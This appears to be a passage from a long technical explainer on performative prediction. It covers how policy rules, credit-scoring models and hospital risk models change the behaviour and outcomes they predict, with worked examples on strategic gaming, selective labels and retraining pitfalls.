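In 1995, Christopher Sims and Tao Zha proposed an older method that uses a new surprise in each period. The new rule holds in both periods, but in the first period people still expect the old rule to apply in the second. The calculation therefore leaves out how people would prepare for the new rule. McKay and Wolf choose the surprise and the announcement together, both in the first period, so that the new rule holds in that period and people expect it to hold in the second. First-period inflation is then 2.25 instead of 2.5.

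A rule that affects many periods requires evidence on as many different shocks, including announcements about policy far in the future. Economists have measured only a few. McKay and Wolf therefore combine the available shocks so that the new rule holds as closely as possible, in the least-squares sense. Their application uses two published series of US monetary shocks, one that affects interest rates fairly briefly and one that affects them more gradually. For an investment shock, the two series were enough to approximate most of the rules they studied quite accurately, though not a rule that held the interest rate constant.

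### What the method assumes

McKay and Wolf assume that the economy responds linearly to policy, so doubling a policy surprise doubles its effect, a cut has the opposite effect to a rise, and neither effect depends on whether the economy is in recession. They consider the method suitable for comparing rules that stabilise the economy around the same long-run position, but less suitable for evaluating a change in the inflation target, which would move that position.

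The assumption that only the path of interest rates matters also rules out models in which people use the central bank's decisions to infer something that the bank knows and they do not. McKay and Wolf cite an early model by Lucas as an example. In such models, people may draw different conclusions from the same interest rate under different rules, so measured responses to past surprises do not carry over to a new rule.

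Fujiwara and Pagan (2024), in *Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression*, accept the theory but doubt that economists can measure the responses it requires. A rise in interest rates might be a surprise or the result of an announcement made last quarter. Data on inflation and interest rates alone can't separate surprises, announcements and disturbances such as oil price changes, because there are three kinds of shock and only two series. Adding another series usually adds another shock too.

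Fujiwara and Pagan show how large the resulting errors can be. In their simplest example, the central bank adopts a rule that holds the interest rate constant. The true response of inflation to an oil shock is then 1.99 in the first period and 1 in the second. When they estimated the effects of the policy shocks with a common regression method, the calculation gave about 0.30 in both periods.

Another example requires six policy shocks. The true responses in the first two periods are 0.49 and 0.23, but the best approximation using only two of the shocks gives 0.24 and −0.22, so the second response has the wrong sign. Another criticism concerns the assumption that policy works only through interest rates. If a surprise also affects confidence or credit directly, the method can fail even when the economist knows every response exactly.

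McKay and Wolf avoid part of the measurement problem by using two shock series that other researchers built from additional information. Fujiwara and Pagan reply that those series may not correspond to the shocks in the theory. For one of the series, the estimated response of inflation was quite different under different estimation methods.

Kitagawa and Martinalli show that a policymaker can choose among announced paths by knowing what policy shocks can achieve in combination, without separating one shock from another. This is another case of Marschak's maxim. The policymaker still has to separate policy shocks from all other disturbances.

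### Acting on an uncertain estimate

Even well-measured responses have sampling error, and policymakers often ignore it by treating the point estimates as true. Suppose that inflation is one point above target and that a unit surprise lowers it by an estimated 0.5. A policymaker who treats this estimate as exact would choose a surprise of 2. But if the true effect is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.25, a larger surprise also increases the risk of missing the target by a wide margin. The expected squared miss is lowest at

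0.5 / (0.5² + 0.25²) = 1.6

Kitagawa and Martinalli study this problem for whole paths of interest rates. They compare the usual approach with a Bayes rule, which minimises expected loss given the uncertainty about the estimates. In simulations based on US monetary policy, the Bayes rule had a lower expected loss in at least 95% of the cases they considered. They also compared regret, which is the loss in excess of the best possible. The median expected regret of the usual approach was almost eight times that of the Bayes rule when policy worked through surprises, and three times when it worked through announcements.

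Likewise, a lender that has estimated how defaults respond to interest rates will tend to change its rates too much if it treats the estimate as exact.

### From policy surprises to random variation in scores

A lender can create its own policy surprises by adding small random amounts to scores or interest rates. Suppose that a group of borrowers pays 10% interest under the incumbent, and 6% of them default. Random variation in rates shows that each extra point of interest raises the default rate by 0.2 points. The candidate would charge an interest rate six points above the default rate it predicts. If r is the change in the interest rate, the candidate's prediction is correct when

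10 + r = 6 + (6 + 0.2r)

The solution is r = 2.5, so the candidate should predict a default rate of 6.5% and charge 12.5%. A prediction of 6% would look best on the held-back records, but the candidate would then charge 12%, and 6.4% of the borrowers would default. The random variation lets the lender find a prediction that is still correct after deployment, without a theory of why people default.

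The lender has some advantages over a central bank. It chose the random amounts itself, so it knows exactly what each surprise was, which avoids the main problem that Fujiwara and Pagan raise. It can also try different amounts on different borrowers at the same time.

However, McKay and Wolf's central assumption, that people respond to the interest rate and not to the rule that sets it, often fails in lending. A household may reasonably care only about the rate, because its own spending can't change the national rate. But a loan applicant can get a better rate by paying down a credit card if the model rewards low balances, so the applicant responds to the rule itself. Random changes in interest rates show how borrowers respond to the price of a loan, but not which features they would alter under the candidate model. To learn that, the lender would have to vary the weights on the features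 and give applicants time to find out about the changes.

Linearity is also less plausible where a score determines approval. Small random changes to scores show what happens to applicants near the present cut-off, who may respond differently from those the candidate model would newly approve. Applicants may also respond more strongly to a rule they expect to last than to a brief trial.

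## When people change the features a model reads

Strategic classification studies how people change their features in response to a scoring rule. It treats scoring as a Stackelberg game, which is a game where one side commits first. An institution publishes a rule, and each person then decides how far to change their features, weighing a better score against the effort and expense of changing them. Perdomo and colleagues point out that the institution's best move is the performatively optimal model, because it has the lowest loss after people have responded.

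### How far people move

Suppose that a model adds up weighted features to give a risk score, θ·x, and that an applicant wants the score to be low. Changing the features from x to x' costs the applicant ‖x' − x‖²/(2ε), so a change twice as large costs four times as much. The applicant chooses x' to minimise the score plus the cost:

θ·x' + ‖x' − x‖²/(2ε)

At the minimum the slope is zero, so θ + (x' − x)/ε = 0, which gives the best response:

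x' = x − εθ

The applicant changes each feature in the direction that lowers the score, by ε times its weight. If ε is 0.1 and card balance has a weight of 2, the applicant lowers the balance by 0.2 units. This lowers the score by 0.4, at a cost of 0.2.

The ε in this formula is also a valid sensitivity for the distribution map. Under models θ and φ, the same applicant's features end up at most ε‖θ − φ‖ apart, so the two populations are at most that far apart too. A lender that knew how hard it is for applicants to change their features could therefore calculate the sensitivity that the error bounds require.

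### A simulation on credit records

Perdomo and colleagues used this formula to simulate retraining on 18,357 credit records from Kaggle, a data-science competition website. About 45% of the records were defaults, and each of the ten features was scaled to a variance of 1. Simulated applicants could change three features: the share of their credit limits in use, the number of open credit lines and the number of real-estate loans. The lender used logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The penalty gives the loss the curvature that the convergence theorem requires.

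With the penalty used in the experiments, the theorem guarantees convergence only if ε is below about 0.027, or possibly an even lower threshold. Of the values tested with full retraining, only 0.01 met this condition. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small but failed to converge when ε was large. A slower method, which adjusts the model by one small step per round instead of refitting it completely, also converged for small values of ε, although every value tested was above the threshold for that method's own guarantee.

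One run used ε = 80. At that value, a weight of only 0.1 on a feature would make every applicant change that feature by eight standard deviations, which is hard to imagine for a feature such as the number of open credit lines.

The simulation uses real credit records, but it assumes how applicants respond, and it assumes that changing a feature never affects repayment. It therefore shows how retraining behaves under a given response, and is not evidence about how borrowers respond. The response formula also moves every applicant by the same amount, so it leaves their ranking unchanged. A model with an unpenalised intercept could cancel this shift by adding a constant to every score, and a single refit would then make it stable for any ε. The loss function that Perdomo and colleagues report rules this out because it penalises every parameter. The failures at large ε therefore depend on how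 they set up the model as well as on how strongly applicants respond.

### Why the best model underuses a feature

Gaming does more damage when some people do more of it than others. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study how much weight to give a feature in this case. A simple example in the same spirit gives each person a true quality, q, which the lender wants to predict, and a private propensity to game, g. The two are unrelated, and each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The model predicts quality by multiplying a single feature by a weight w. People game more when the weight is larger, so the feature is

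x = q + wg

Now take a model with weight w and test it on data produced by a model with weight v. Its average squared loss is

(1 − w)² + w²v²

The first term is the loss from giving too little weight to real differences in quality, and the second is the noise from gaming. Once the model is deployed, v equals w and the loss becomes (1 − w)² + w⁴.

If nobody has gamed the feature yet, it equals quality, so a model with w = 1 has an offline loss of 0. After deployment its loss is 1, which is no better than predicting the average for everyone.

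Retraining sets the new weight to 1/(1 + v²), where v is the currently deployed weight. Starting from clean data, the lender deploys weights of 1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, eventually settling at 0.68. A weight of 0.59 would give the lowest loss once deployed.

| Model | Weight | Loss on clean data | Loss once deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to clean data | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stable under retraining | 0.68 | 0.101 | 0.318 |
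| Optimal | 0.59 | 0.168 | 0.289 |

The clean data rank the three models in exactly the wrong order. Retraining also comes close to the best model but then moves away from it. The fourth model has a weight of 0.61 and a deployed loss of 0.291, but retraining on its data raises the weight to 0.73 and the deployed loss to 0.356.

As in the coin example, retraining would replace the optimal model. On the data that model produces, the best-fitting weight is 0.74, which appears to cut the loss from 0.289 to 0.258. Deploying it would lead people to game more, and the loss would rise to 0.370. A larger weight uses more of the information in the feature but also makes the feature noisier, and a regression on existing data captures only the first effect. Frankel and Kartik prove more generally, for their setting, that the best rule an institution can commit to responds less to the data than the rule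 that retraining settles on, even though the institution would always see an apparent gain from responding more.

Some institutions can commit to a weight more easily than others. In slides on the same work, Frankel and Kartik give government targeting as a case where the designer can commit, and lending on credit scores as one where a competitive market determines the outcome. A small bank that gives a feature more weight barely changes how much people game it, so the bank gains by using the feature fully. If every bank does this, the market ends up at the stable weight, and reaching the better weight would take regulation or collusion.

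*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) shows that gaming can improve predictions if the people who find it easiest are also the ones the institution wants to select, because the effort is then a signal of quality. If everyone is equally good at gaming, the paper's model loses no accuracy, but people still have to make the effort.

### Gaming and real improvement

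Changing a feature can also change the outcome that the model predicts. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a family that buys books after learning that a model of students' success counts the books in a household. The family has gamed the model if nobody reads the books, but if the child reads them and learns more, the outcome improves along with the feature.

The weight example can include both cases. Let r be the share of each person's change that is real, so that quality becomes q + rwg. The deployed loss is then

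(1 − w)² + w²(r − w)²

For the model with w = 1, this is 1 if all the change is gaming, 0.25 if half of it is real, and 0 if all of it is real. The clean data are identical in the three cases, so the lender can't use them to tell whether the model will fail completely or remain perfect.

To estimate r, the lender needs to know how changing the feature would affect repayment, which is a causal question. The lender can't answer it from the weight in a fitted model, because a regression can give low card balances the same weight whether they help people repay or are just a habit of cautious borrowers. Miller, Milli and Hardt summed up the point in the title of a 2020 paper, *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise*.

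A lender can respond by using only features it believes cause the outcome. Björkegren and colleagues object that this approach usually treats a feature as either impossible to manipulate or worthless, when people can change most behaviour with some effort or expense. People can also game a causal feature if they can fake the record of it. For example, income helps people repay loans, but an applicant can overstate it.

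### A field experiment in Kenya

To choose the right weights, an institution has to know how hard each feature is for people to change. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured this difficulty and then tested the resulting models on people who had a reason to game them. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before.

Researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of how each person used their phone, such as calls, texts and battery levels. The app imitated those of digital lenders, which turn phone records into credit scores. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to predictions of characteristics such as income and intelligence.

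In the first stage, the app gave each participant a randomly chosen offer every week. Some offers rewarded a single behaviour, for example with 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Others paid a flat amount and gave no reason to change anything. The researchers used the results to fit a version of the best-response formula with a separate cost for each behaviour:

change in behaviour = reward per action / cost

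The table shows some of their cost estimates and the response each one implies for a typical participant.

| Behaviour | Cost (cents per action²) | Extra actions a week at one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Being texted by another person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

The individual estimates can be imprecise. A simpler regression estimates that people sent 25 extra texts for each cent of reward, with a standard error of 16. Participants at the 90th percentile of ability to change their behaviour also found it twice as easy as those at the 10th.

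In the second stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to people whose phone use matched a characteristic such as high income. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an ordinary model or a manipulation-aware one. The ordinary model was a LASSO, a linear regression that drops less useful features. The manipulation-aware model was also linear, but the researchers chose its weights to minimise the error they expected after people responded to it. They also randomised whether participants saw the formula and a calculator for working out their earnings.

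To predict income, the ordinary model deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The manipulation-aware model cut this to 0.11 cents and deducted a further 0.12 cents for each text sent or received in the evening, a behaviour somewhat harder to change. It did not use the total number of texts received, which the ordinary model rewarded.

The researchers measured error as the typical gap between what a person received and what their true characteristic warranted (the root mean squared error). These figures are averages across all the characteristics they tested.

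| Conditions | Ordinary model | Manipulation-aware model |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks with no incentive to change behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Deployed with the formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Deployed with the formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The ordinary model does better by 8 cents on the earlier data, which an offline test would use. Once people know the formula, it does worse by 51 cents, or 11%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). The difference for income alone is not significant (p = 0.495). This reversal is the best evidence here that the problem in the weight example occurs with real people.

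The researchers' model of behaviour also predicted the errors under disclosure. It predicted an error of $4.02 for the manipulation-aware model, close to the actual $4.13, and $7.78 for the ordinary model, far above the actual $4.64. It ranked the two correctly but greatly overestimated the damage from gaming.

The size of the advantage may not carry over to other predictions. According to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), the researchers favoured characteristics for which the two methods gave sufficiently different models, and they acknowledge that this tends to select cases more sensitive to manipulation. The phone features also explained only about 3% of the variation in income and about 3% in intelligence.

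We can learn little about improvement from the experiment, because the researchers compared each prediction with a characteristic they had recorded beforehand, which a participant's response could not change. Participants also had only a week to respond to each offer, while loan applicants may have months.

A lender that can't run such an experiment might start with informed guesses. The researchers asked 171 people, mostly online survey workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The guesses correlated with the measured costs at only 0.30. In a simulation of income prediction with the formula disclosed, using the guessed costs still reduced the error from $3.88 to $3.64, while using the measured costs reduced it to $3.59. For intelligence, the guesses made almost no difference.

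Björkegren and colleagues also simulated repeated retraining using the measured costs. After about four rounds, the retrained model performed nearly as well as the manipulation-aware model, but it then got worse. The model that predicted intelligence eventually did worse than it had before any retraining.

### Keeping the rule secret

Many institutions rely on secrecy instead. Benefits agencies, for example, often keep their selection criteria confidential. In the Kenyan experiment, secrecy worked well for the week that each offer lasted. With the formula hidden, the ordinary model's error was only 12 cents higher than in weeks without incentives. Participants did not seem to work out which behaviour would be rewarded. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the rewarded direction, compared with 75.4% when participants could see the formula.

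Disclosing the formula raised the ordinary model's error by 23%, but switching to the manipulation-aware model at the same time limited the increase to 9.3%. Switching models can therefore prevent much of the added error when an institution has to explain its decisions. The European Union's data protection law, for example, requires "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems.

Secrecy also makes offline evaluation more reliable for a time. If applicants don't know that a lender has replaced its incumbent model φ with a candidate θ, they keep adapting to φ, so their features still resemble those in the test data until they find out. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a fraudster who spent several months studying a lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day. Before then, the lender's records might have shown little sign that its model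 was vulnerable.

People can also guess part of a rule from the questions an institution asks. Björkegren and colleagues (2020) cite a study in Indonesia in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey. They also cite evidence from Colombia, where local officials learned the eligibility rule for a social programme and the manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

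Uncertainty about a rule can discourage gaming, since cautious people put less effort into a change that may not be rewarded. But it discourages real improvement for the same reason. An applicant who doesn't know that paying off debt would help has less reason to do it.

An institution could go further and publish one model while using another. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. The institution's loss is then Risk(θ, D(φ)), where θ is the model it uses and φ is the one it publishes. The formula is the same as for offline risk, but here it gives the loss after deployment. In the weight example, a lender could announce that the feature has no weight, so that nobody games it, and secretly give it a weight of 1. Its loss would be 0, compared with 0.289 for the best model it could use openly.

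An institution that chooses two models can always make them the same, so its minimum loss is never higher than if it chose only one. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues also consider institutions that limit their own deception to protect their reputation or avoid losing users. They find that these limits do not adequately protect the people being scored, and argue that regulators should hold institutions accountable for deceptive deployment.

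## When a decision changes the outcome or hides it

A lender's records depend on its model even if applicants don't change any of their features. Refusing a loan hides whether the applicant would have repaid it, and charging a higher interest rate can change whether the borrower repays.

Hidden outcomes and changed outcomes need different remedies. Suppose the lender knew how every refused applicant would have fared on its present terms. It could then calculate a candidate model's full offline risk, but not the model's performative risk, because the model would set different terms.

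Some hidden outcomes are facts that nobody has checked, such as a disease in a patient who was never tested. Others are events that the decision made impossible. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a defendant held in jail until trial cannot fail to appear. Likewise, an applicant who is denied a loan cannot default on it. In both cases, the hidden outcome is what would have happened under the opposite decision.

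### Outcomes recorded only for some people

When a decision hides the outcome for some people, researchers call the outcomes selective labels, after a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues on bail decisions. Suppose a lender approves 60% of its applicants and 5% of those default, which is 3% of all applicants. If the lender had approved everyone, the default rate would have been between 3%, if all the refused applicants had repaid, and 43%, if all of them had defaulted. A larger sample would make both limits more precise but would not remove the gap between them. The gap is wider for a benefits agency that investigates only a few claims.

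The same gap affects comparisons between models. Suppose the incumbent predicts a 20% risk for every refused applicant, the candidate predicts 10%, and their predictions are the same for everyone else. For a refused applicant who would have repaid, the candidate's squared loss is lower by 0.03. For one who would have defaulted, it is higher by 0.17. The candidate is therefore better only if fewer than 15% of the refused applicants would have defaulted. The lender doesn't need the exact rate to choose between the models, but it can't tell from its records on approved borrowers whether the rate is above or below 15%.

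### What narrows the range

Evaluators usually assume that refused applicants would have defaulted as often as approved applicants with the same recorded features. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that this assumption reduces the range to a single value, provided that people with every combination of features had some chance of approval. That condition fails whenever a lender refuses everyone below a cut-off score, because no approved applicants have the same features as the refused ones. The assumption itself fails if the decision-maker saw something missing from the records, such as how an applicant behaved in an interview.

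De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argued that when decisions determine which outcomes are observed, standard corrections for biased samples often fail, even if the records include every factor behind the decisions. They suggested using agreement among experts instead. If several experts would all reject a case, the analyst assumes that it would have turned out badly. This fills in many missing outcomes, but if the experts share a prejudice, the data will record their prejudiced judgments as outcomes.

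A weaker assumption gives a narrower range instead of a single value. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops ways to estimate bounds on a model's performance when unrecorded factors influence both the decision and the outcome. In the example, a lender might assume that refused applicants are between one and four times as risky as approved ones. The default rate among refused applicants would then be between 5% and 20%, and the rate for the whole pool between 5% and 11%. Lenders' own methods for guessing the missing outcomes are known as reject inference.

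Differences between decision-makers can narrow the range without any assumption about the refused applicants' risk. Suppose a lender assigns applicants at random to three loan officers, so that each sees the same mix of people, apart from chance differences.

| Officer | Share approved | Defaults among those approved | Possible default rate if everyone were approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 3% to 43% |
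| B | 85% | 8% | 6.8% to 21.8% |
| C | 80% | 9% | 7.2% to 27.2% |

The true rate is the same for all three groups, so it must lie where all three ranges overlap, between 7.2% and 21.8%. B, the most lenient officer, narrows the range the most because fewer of B's outcomes are missing. C narrows it further by approving some defaulters of a kind that B refuses.

In a 2017 study, Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences in judges' leniency to compare an algorithm with the judges, a method they called contraction. In the lending example, the lender would start with the 85% of applicants that B approved and use the candidate model to refuse the riskiest until only 60% of B's applicants remained. The lender knows what happened to all of these, so it can compare their default rate with A's 5%. Chen, Li and Mao (2023) report in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*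 that the 2017 study found algorithms could outperform some judges in reducing repeat offences. Kleinberg and colleagues also used judges' leniency in a 2018 study of bail.

Contraction can only test a candidate model that is stricter than the most lenient decision-maker. It gives no evidence about the 15% of applicants that B refused, who may include the people a new model is meant to reach. It also requires applicants to be assigned to decision-makers close to randomly. Chen and colleagues treat the choice of decision-maker as an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects the decision but has no other influence on the outcome. If lenient officers also helped struggling borrowers to reschedule, the comparison would mix the effect of their decisions with the effect of that help. Once a lender replaces its officers with one model and one cut-off, the differences in leniency that contraction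 relies on disappear.

### Retraining on approved applicants

A lender with one model and one cut-off can go badly wrong by retraining, even if its predictions influence nobody. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a small example in which every applicant would repay. One feature, x, is −1 for 90% of applicants and +1 for the other 10%. The model predicts repayment with probability σ(θx), where the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and θ lies between 0 and some maximum B. The lender approves anyone whose predicted probability is at least 50%.

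If the lender could see everyone's outcomes, the best choice would be θ = 0, which predicts 50% for everybody. Any larger θ would lower the prediction for the 90%, who do repay. But if the lender starts with any θ above 0, it approves only applicants with x = +1. All of them repay, so refitting the model raises θ to its maximum, B, which is as far from the best choice as the model allows.

If B is 3, for example, the retrained model predicts a 95% probability of repayment for the applicants it approves and 5% for the rest. Its average log loss is 0.05 on the approved applicants and 2.75 on the whole population, compared with 0.69 for the model that predicts 50% for everyone. Retraining again changes nothing, so the model would pass a stability check on the lender's records. The example is contrived, because a model that could also adjust its average prediction would have fitted everyone.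 It still shows that retraining on approved applicants can settle on the wrong model even when the population doesn't respond to the model.

As a remedy, Valdrighi and colleagues have the lender set a lower and an upper limit on each refused applicant's probability of repayment. The expected loss changes linearly with that probability, so it is highest at one of the two limits. The lender then fits the model by minimizing the actual loss on approved applicants plus a smooth approximation of this worst-case loss on refused ones.

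If retraining on everyone's outcomes would converge to a stable model, the method keeps the lender's model within a fixed distance of it. Suppose that each round with full outcomes would halve the distance to the stable model, and that the missing outcomes can move one refit by at most 0.05. The lender's model then ends up at most 0.05/(1 − 0.5) = 0.1 from the stable model. The 0.05 shrinks if the lender refuses fewer people or sets narrower limits. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that retraining with missing outcomes keeps the model near the stable one, but not that it converges.

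The limits could always be 0% and 100%, but the lender can narrow them if similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. Suppose the probability changes by at most 15 percentage points per unit of distance between applicants' features. If approved applicants of one type repay 80% of the time, refused applicants one unit away would repay between 65% and 95% of the time. Each new model may approve people whom earlier ones refused, which narrows the limits further.

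Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a simulated lending market, using credit scores from the Federal Reserve's 2007 report and an invented response to each model. Over 400 rounds, the average gap between the limits for refused applicants fell to about 0.08. The model's loss came close to that of a lender that saw every outcome. Retraining only on approved applicants produced a model further from the stable one, and adding approved applicants from earlier rounds hardly helped.

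The remedy's weakness is that the simulated lender knew the figure of 0.15 in advance. A lender can't estimate it from approved applicants alone, because two repayment patterns can be identical for everyone it approved and differ for everyone it refused. When Valdrighi and colleagues estimated a cautious value from 2,000 applicants approved at random, they got 0.287, and the final loss rose by only 0.001. The remedy works with a rough figure, at least in this market, but the lender needs expert knowledge or some random approvals to obtain one.

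### Outcomes that depend on the prediction

Changed outcomes call for a different quantity. Let X be a person's features, ŷ the prediction and Y the outcome. The expected outcome when the prediction is set by intervention is

E[Y | X, do(ŷ)]

In the formula, "do" means that someone sets the prediction to ŷ, whatever the model would have predicted. In the simplest form of outcome performativity, a borrower with given features might have a 20% chance of default if the lender predicts 20% and a 15% chance if it predicts 10%, because the lower prediction brings a lower interest rate.

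A lender that knew this function could evaluate any candidate model offline. For each past applicant, it would compute the model's prediction, look up the expected outcome under that prediction and calculate the loss. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask when past data are enough to learn the function. They assume that predictions do not alter people's features and that a model affects each person only through that person's own prediction.

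The data must include the old model's predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare a prediction to a medical treatment, whose effect nobody can estimate without knowing who received it. Most public datasets omit predictions. A lender that kept its old models and all their inputs can recompute most of its predictions, but not random adjustments or changes staff made by hand.

Recording the predictions is necessary but usually not enough. Suppose the incumbent scores people on a single number x and predicts a default risk of x%, and x% of them do default. The records fit each explanation in this table equally well.

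| Explanation | Default rate at x = 20 under the incumbent | Default rate at x = 20 if a candidate predicts 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction has no effect | 20% | 20% |
| Half of the risk comes from x and half from the prediction | 20% | 15% |
| The prediction determines the risk | 20% | 10% |

The incumbent model always gives people with x = 20 the same prediction, so the lender has never observed their outcomes under a different one. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that whenever the deployed model is deterministic, meaning that the same features always produce the same prediction, identifying the effect of predictions on outcomes from the data requires further assumptions.

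### What makes the effect identifiable

The most direct solution is to add small random amounts to the scores, as in the earlier example of random interest rates, so that people with the same features receive different predictions. The lender can then evaluate any candidate whose predictions the incumbent might also have given to the same people. If the random amounts never exceed two percentage points, the lender can evaluate only candidates whose predictions stay within two points of the incumbent's. Some organisations already add noise to protect privacy. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues doubt that lenders could assign interest rates at random under current regulation, but randomness in decisions based on the predictions can also work.

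Without randomness, the lender can sometimes estimate the effect of the predictions by comparing their shape with the shape of the outcomes. Suppose x affects default directly along a straight line, while the incumbent's predictions follow the curve x + 0.01x². If the recorded default rates follow x + 0.005x², the curved part must come from the predictions. It is half as large in the outcomes as in the predictions, so each extra point of predicted risk adds half a point of actual risk. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call this identification through overparameterization, because the incumbent is more complex than the direct relation between features and outcomes. They expect this to be common with modern models. But the lender has to assume that the direct relation is simple. If it were curved too, the same calculation would attribute to the predictions an effect they do not have.

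Predictions that take only a few values offer another way to estimate a prediction's effect. Suppose the model labels people "high risk" above a cut-off and "low risk" below it, and the default rate jumps from 12% to 15% at the cut-off. People just above and just below it are almost identical, so the label probably accounts for the three-point increase. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

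Both methods need the effect of the prediction to be separable, meaning that it is the same for everyone regardless of their features. That is doubtful in lending, where a higher interest rate could ruin a low-income borrower but barely affect a rich one. Without separability, the jump shows the effect only for people near the cut-off.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the methods on census data with a simulated response to predictions. They fitted a second model that used the first model's predictions as an extra feature, then tested it on the outcomes that would occur if a very different model replaced the first. When the first model was deterministic and linear, the extra feature made the results worse, because the second model attributed the outcomes entirely to the predictions. When they added noise, gave the first model squared terms or rounded its predictions, the second model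 did about as well as one trained on data from the replacement. With 200,000 records, even a little noise was enough. With 5,000, the errors grew as the replacement moved further from the first model, so they recommend updating a model in small steps.

The assumption that each person responds only to their own prediction may also fail. If a lender raises interest rates for many people in one town, local shops may lose business and their owners may default too. An experiment that changes a few people's predictions would miss this effect.

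People who act on a prediction also need to know how past cases were handled. *2-Step Agent* (2026) gives an example, adapted here to medicine. A perfectly calibrated model predicts an outcome of 2 for a patient, where higher is better. The patient's features alone account for 1. Past patients received one unit of treatment above a standard dose, and a doctor who knows this concludes that a unit adds 1 and gives the treatment. Another doctor wrongly believes that past patients received one unit less than the standard dose. That doctor concludes from the same prediction that treatment does harm and withholds it, which lowers the patient's expected outcome by 1.

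### When help makes a model look wrong

Suppose a hospital's model predicts that patients in a certain group each have a 30% risk of an emergency admission. The hospital offers extra care to anyone with a predicted risk of at least 20%, and the care halves the risk. Only 15% of the group are then admitted, so the model appears to have predicted twice the true risk. The hospital refits the model to the new records, and the model now predicts 15%. That is below the cut-off, so the extra care stops and the risk returns to 30%.

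| Model | Predicted risk | Extra care | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | Yes | 15% |
| Refitted once | 15% | No | 30% |
| Refitted twice | 30% | Yes | 15% |

Each new model is correct about the data used to fit it but wrong about what happens next. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. The original model estimates the risk without a score. The refitted model estimates the risk after people have acted on the original score, but the hospital then removes that score, which had prompted the care. They compare this to a flu vaccination campaign that works so well that the risk looks low when it is reassessed, and vaccination no longer seems necessary.

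The error can also distort the estimated effect of a particular feature. In another of their examples, a model shows that a certain drug raises the risk of emergency admission, so doctors take patients off it. The records list these patients as on the drug, because they were taking it when the model scored them, but few were later admitted. A model fitted to these records would underestimate the drug's danger.

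Retraining can converge if care increases gradually with the score. Suppose care lowers the actual risk from 30% to 30% − z/2, where z is the predicted risk. Successive predictions are then 30%, 15%, 22.5%, 18.75% and so on, approaching 20%, where predicted and actual risk are equal. Liley and colleagues prove that exactly one such point exists whenever higher scores lead to more help and help lowers risk. If the actual risk at that point falls by one percentage point or more for each extra point of predicted risk, retraining ends up alternating between two values unless it started at that point.

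Retraining may leave patients worse off even when it reaches a stable balance. The model that predicts 20% is stable and well calibrated, but the original model kept the actual risk at 15%, even though its predictions looked wrong. The stable model uses less care, so whether the change is worthwhile depends on the cost of that care. Liley and colleagues show that retraining does not in general find the best use of a limited budget.

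Liley and colleagues also show how a hospital could reject a better type of model. In a simulation, they compared a crude model that divides people into two risk levels with a logistic regression. If nobody acted on the scores, the average gap between predicted and true risk would be 0.124 for the crude model and 0.056 for the regression. But when they deployed the crude model and fitted the regression to the data that followed, the regression's gap was 0.197. Someone comparing each model's performance in its own period would conclude that the regression was worse. They recommend comparing both models on data from the same period before deciding whether the model or the intervention is responsible for the difference.

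The hospital could leave one group of patients unscored to measure the risk without help, though those patients would lose any benefit of the score. It could also record the help each patient receives and include it in the model. Or it could keep using the original score and treat the new one as an estimate of the risk that remains. In the example, patients would get the usual care for their 30% score, and the hospital would use the new 15% score to decide whether they needed more. Liley and colleagues call this successive adjuvancy. It avoids withdrawing help that works, but it can become expensive, and in some of their simulations the scores behaved chaotically.

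### When harm makes a model look right

The opposite mistake is to keep a harmful model because it still predicts well. Hospitals often judge a model by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen person with the outcome above one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues study how the AUC changes after deployment. In their radiotherapy example, a hospital that had treated everyone stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours. Suppose the two types of tumour are equally common. Under the old policy, 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 50% of those with fast-growing ones survived for six months. Without treatment, survival in the second group drops to 30%. Overall survival falls from 60% to 50%, while the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because survival now differs more between the two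 groups.

A model's AUC can fall because the model is helping people. Suppose two groups of equal size have risks of 30% and 10%, and neither has been receiving help. If a model directs help to the first group and halves its risk, the overall rate falls from 20% to 12.5%, and the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would withdraw the model even though it was preventing harm.

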